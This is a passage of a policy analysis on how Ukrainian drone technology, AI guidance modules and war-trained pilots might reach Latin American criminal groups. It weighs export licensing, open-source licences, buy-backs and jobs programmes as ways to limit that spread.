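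Investigators could also miss AI guidance. Ginn and Goodwin say a drone brought down a Colombian police helicopter in August 2025, but UNMAS says the cause was either a drone or mines at the landing site. When investigators can't agree on whether a drone was involved, they are unlikely to establish what steered it. A recovered drone's serial numbers, navigation data or software may lead them to its maker or operator, but damage, encryption and deliberate erasure often prevent this. The encryption that stops Russia from copying a Ukrainian module could also make a stolen one harder to trace. None of these reports identifies a Ukrainian guidance module in a criminal drone.

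### Fighters who went to Ukraine to learn

The claim that criminals join Ukraine's army to learn drone warfare appears in many articles, but several retell the same two newspaper investigations. Ynetnews summarises one, by the Financial Times in August 2026. Taras Palianytsia, an officer at the Ukrainian defence ministry's recruitment centre for foreigners, said that several Colombian volunteers had links to criminal organisations, and that Ukraine had screened them out and sent them home. This is good evidence that people tried this, because it comes from a named official with no obvious reason to invent it.

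Screening has not always worked. Forces News' *Foreign volunteers who fought for Ukraine being courted* identifies a Comando Vermelho member who got through, and Ginn and Goodwin mention October 2025 reports that a Mexican cartel member joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones.

The second investigation, by The Washington Post in September 2026, is about people who learned to fly drones in the war before they had contact with cartels. According to unomasuno's *Cárteles mexicanos entrenan drones con veteranos colombianos de la guerra en Ucrania*, Mexican groups pay large sums to Latin Americans returning from the war, or coerce them, to fly drones. The investigation relied on an American official and other people with direct knowledge. The European Conservative's *From Combat to Contract Killings* reports that a Europol official, Andy Kraag, has also warned that criminals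 recruit veterans of the war, including some whom cartels had sent there.

The evidence is weaker on what these people did afterwards. The number who took such skills home is unknown, and these accounts don't link a particular veteran to a particular attack. Even The American Mind's *How the Drug Lords Learned Drone War in Ukraine*, an opinion article that calls for urgent American action, concedes that neither US intelligence nor the media had publicly verified that the infiltration was continuing. The skills described are those of pilots and technicians, and none of the accounts describes anyone leaving with a guidance model.

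Criminals can also learn at home from the combat footage and tactical analysis that circulate online, according to *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. War on the Rocks, a security website, mentions an allegation that Russia trained Colombian armed groups, and argues that Latin American criminals develop methods of their own. It cites a smuggling submarine that the Colombian navy seized in July 2025, which was built for remote control through a Starlink terminal. SpaceX could disconnect such a vessel if it identified the terminal.

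Outside Latin America, the best-documented transfer is of soldiers. IntelliNews' *Colombia's battle-hardened veterans fuel Ukraine's front lines* cites an investigation by the Colombian outlet La Silla Vacía, which found that up to 380 Colombians have served since 2024 alongside Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the country's army. Their service shows how readily military experience crosses borders, but it isn't evidence that Ukrainian drones or AI guidance reached Sudan. Myanmar's resistance built its drones with help from the internet, also without any documented AI targeting.

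### The legal routes out

Ukraine has announced that it is opening arms exports, but the new route was still closed in autumn 2026. Under the ordinary procedure, the defence and foreign ministries, two intelligence agencies and the security service must approve an application. A commission attached to the National Security and Defence Council then makes the final decision, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026). The commission resumed work in February 2026 after a long pause, then stopped again for just over a month in the summer.

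LB.ua reported that on 7 October President Zelensky approved new members for the commission, including a representative of the state arms company Ukrainian Defence Industry. The company knows the products well, but it also sells weapons, so a startup may need a competitor's approval.

Resolution No. 875 of 1 July was supposed to make exports faster. If the five bodies agree and the product isn't on a list of critical weapons, the State Service for Export Control can issue a permit without the commission. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that states with a "Drone Deal", an intergovernmental agreement with Ukraine, could buy weapons and technology and work directly with makers, according to the Centre for Investigative Journalism. After three months the fast track had produced no permits. Laichter (2026) explains in *Why Ukraine's fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*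 that officials had not finished the lists of critical products or eligible countries.

Under the resolution, exporters must also pay the state 20% of the price of finished products and 30% of the price of components. A maker that sold abroad at the domestic profit cap would charge $125 for a drone that cost $100 to build, and the state would take the entire $25 profit. Component makers could lose money. In an example from the makers' association Tech Force in UA, a Chinese sensor sells for $150 and its Ukrainian equivalent costs $120 to make. If the Ukrainian firm matched the Chinese price, it would keep $105 and lose $15 on each sensor.

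Ihor Fomenko, who heads a federation of more than 700 defence companies, wants charges of 5–7% for drones, payable after delivery. He also wants the government to list banned destinations instead of permitted ones, so that makers don't lose markets in Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to UNN. A sale to an unfamiliar buyer would then not have to wait for the government to check the buyer. It could go ahead unless somebody noticed a problem, such as an official who resells drones to an armed group.

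An export licence can forbid the buyer to pass a product on, but after delivery Ukraine depends largely on the buyer to obey. This is especially true of software, because a buyer can copy it without shipping anything that customs officers could inspect. According to *Ukraine-made drones, navigation software primed for first exports* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), navigation software was among the first products that Ukrainian makers were preparing to export.

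Joint production transfers more, because the foreign factory needs the designs and sometimes the code. Ukraine can't take that knowledge back if relations worsen, and the partner country's export law will govern much of what the factory sells. The Ukrainian maker keeps some leverage if the factory still needs its updates. A contract should therefore specify who may export the product and who may alter the guidance software.

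Defense News reports that allied firms also gain from the ministry's combat footage, though they can't take it away or directly access the sensitive databases connected to Delta. Only the trained model leaves Ukraine by this route, and it may fit on a memory stick.

### What the authors of open-source software can forbid

Many drone makers start from software that anyone may download and change. An open-source autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and on its route. Makers can add a published vision program that recognises or follows objects. A criminal group can download the same programs as a Ukrainian startup, but it still has to make them work together reliably.

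The original developers control this software mainly through copyright licences. Some autopilots use the GNU General Public License, which requires a company that distributes a modified version to offer its customers the source code. A brigade might therefore have a right to the modified autopilot code on its drones, even if the maker wants to keep it secret. That right would not normally cover a separate guidance program that the maker wrote itself. Other licences require little more than credit to the original developers.

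An open-source licence can't forbid military use. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition most of the field accepts, does not recognise a licence as open source if it excludes a field of activity. Developers can abandon open source and publish their next version under a licence that bans use in weapons, but if many volunteers contributed, they may all have to agree. People who have the old version can generally keep using it on the old terms.

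Even a valid ban would mainly affect people who obey the law. A startup seeking foreign investment might comply, but a cartel has no reason to worry about a copyright claim. The developers can refuse to answer a weapons maker's questions or fix faults it reports, which could delay a small team, but they can't switch off copies already in use.

### What happens when orders fall

Iryna Zabolotna, Brave1's operations director, told 24 Kanal in August 2026 that the organization worked with more than 2,500 companies on over 5,000 products and was already thinking about the end of the war. Few of these companies could survive on peacetime orders from Ukraine alone, and their wartime permits will expire.

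The government presents the defence industry as a driver of economic recovery, which makes exports central to its plans. Laichter reports that a Ukrainian unit contracted in June for first-person-view drones at about $513 each, while a Pentagon programme set a price of $4,500 for drones with similar key specifications. But if peace halved the Ukrainian market, which was worth $6.8 billion in 2025, firms would have to sell about 750,000 drones a year at the Pentagon's price to replace the lost sales. Exports will probably save the best firms, while many others close or merge.

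A bankrupt firm leaves behind stock, code and unemployed engineers. Creditors could sell the code to whoever pays most, so the ministry would need a right to approve the buyer. Fomenko warns that Ukraine may lose its engineers and technology if it holds back exports. His warning is plausible, though he speaks for companies that want to export. Strict licensing may lead engineers who know how to build a drone to move abroad, even if it keeps the drone itself in Ukraine.

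Colombia has seen military expertise spread after a war. Its government signed a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas in 2016, but factions that rejected it recruited former FARC explosives experts. UNMAS traces today's drone attacks partly to those experts' experience.

Former government soldiers spread their skills too. About 10,000 people leave the Colombian forces every year, many in their early forties with small pensions, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Networks formed through years of American military aid and recruitment by private security firms took some of them to Yemen and Sudan. Mexican cartels hired others, many of whom say recruiters tricked them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexican cartels are now recruiting Colombian mercenaries* (2025). The United States had spent billions of dollars on the Colombian army but had no control over where Colombian soldiers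 worked after they left.

Ukraine could release far more people at once, though most will have homes and families to return to, and drone engineers should find civilian work more easily than infantrymen. But the veterans in the reports about cartels are foreign volunteers, and a Ukrainian jobs programme wouldn't reach a pilot who has gone home to Colombia.

### Which controls work on which route

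The ratings below are judgements based on these cases.

| Control | Drones | Modules | Code and models | Data | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licensing | Good for legal sales | Good for legal sales | Weak | Some use | Weak |
| Registration of makers | Helps tracing | Helps tracing | Weak | Helps vet users | Weak |
| Usage locks | Delay misuse | Good if the maker holds the key | Weak for open source | Good on the ministry's platform | None |
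| Buy-back | Good for surplus | Good for surplus | None | None | None |
| Jobs for specialists | Indirect | Indirect | Reduce the motive to sell | Indirect | Best available |

UNMAS reports that Colombian groups recruit or hire technicians who can bypass the restrictions in factory software. An expiry date inside an encrypted guidance module would be harder to remove, but a failed renewal could leave a Ukrainian crew with useless drones mid-battle. Ukraine could avoid that danger by putting expiry dates only in modules for export or long-term storage.

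Colombia's registration rules have a similar gap. The country did not require authorisation for drones weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms, and the armed groups mostly use drones of 1 to 25 kilograms. A bill from July 2025 would make registration and remote identification compulsory, but it was still before the Senate that October. A register could lead police to the lawful owner from whom a criminal bought or stole a drone, even though criminals won't register drones themselves. Ukraine could trace guidance modules in the same way by numbering each one and recording which unit received it.

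Buying back ordinary drones would be cheap, since 100,000 at $500 each would cost $50 million. But official stock lists will be incomplete, because charities delivered many drones directly and front-line workshops built or altered others. So Ukraine would have to pay for drones without demanding paperwork, at least for a short period, and it should pay more for guidance modules.

After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid former weapons scientists, including many in Ukraine, to do civilian research. Those scientists mostly worked at known institutes. Drone builders are harder to find, since some learned at home and never worked for a registered firm.

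Bhaskar, Magoge and Hashimy (2025), in *Technology Transfer in the Era of Military Conflict*, argue that humanitarian law treaties leave wartime technology transfers largely unregulated. They propose extending Article 36 legal reviews to these transfers. A review could make an exporting state check how a guidance module behaves around civilians before selling it, which ordinary licensing may not do. But it would cover only transfers the state knows about, so it would not address smuggling or free software.

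### Is it too late to stop the spread?

GNET writes that criminals' adoption of drones is no longer in doubt, and that the open question is how quickly and in what form they will use methods from the battlefield. An expert quoted in Diálogo Américas, a regional security magazine, gives the usual reply to calls for tighter control: "drone technology is within reach of practically anyone". Ginn and Goodwin agree that batteries, motors and autopilots are widely available online. The reply is largely right for manually flown drones, because criminals used them before 2022 and could continue to do so even if Ukraine exported no more.

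The evidence of spread is weaker for AI guidance. Ginn and Goodwin asked serving Ukrainian drone pilots about several criminal scenarios and concluded that human expertise remains the main requirement. They judged that an AI mode that follows or attacks a target by itself would cost criminals more, be hard to obtain and work unreliably, though they add that each obstacle is shrinking. This is expert judgement about hypothetical crimes, but it fits the lack of AI guidance in the recorded attacks and suggests that a group needs more than a downloaded vision program to build a working weapon.

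Criminals' demand for terminal guidance may grow as governments defend themselves against drones. Colombia plans to spend about $1.7 billion on an anti-drone shield, and Mexico has placed 165 counter-drone systems along its northern border. Where these systems jam radio links, criminals will have the same reason to want terminal guidance that Ukrainian pilots had. Fibre-optic drones also get round jamming, and they seem to have reached criminals before terminal guidance did.

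A finished guidance module would save a group most of the difficult work. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 by the end of 2025. Crews have used up many in attacks, and the number left in storage is not public. If 1% of that total reached criminals, they would have 500 modules, more than the 333 drone attacks that Colombia's defence ministry recorded in 2025. Ukraine should therefore start counting its unused modules while brigades still have officers responsible for them.
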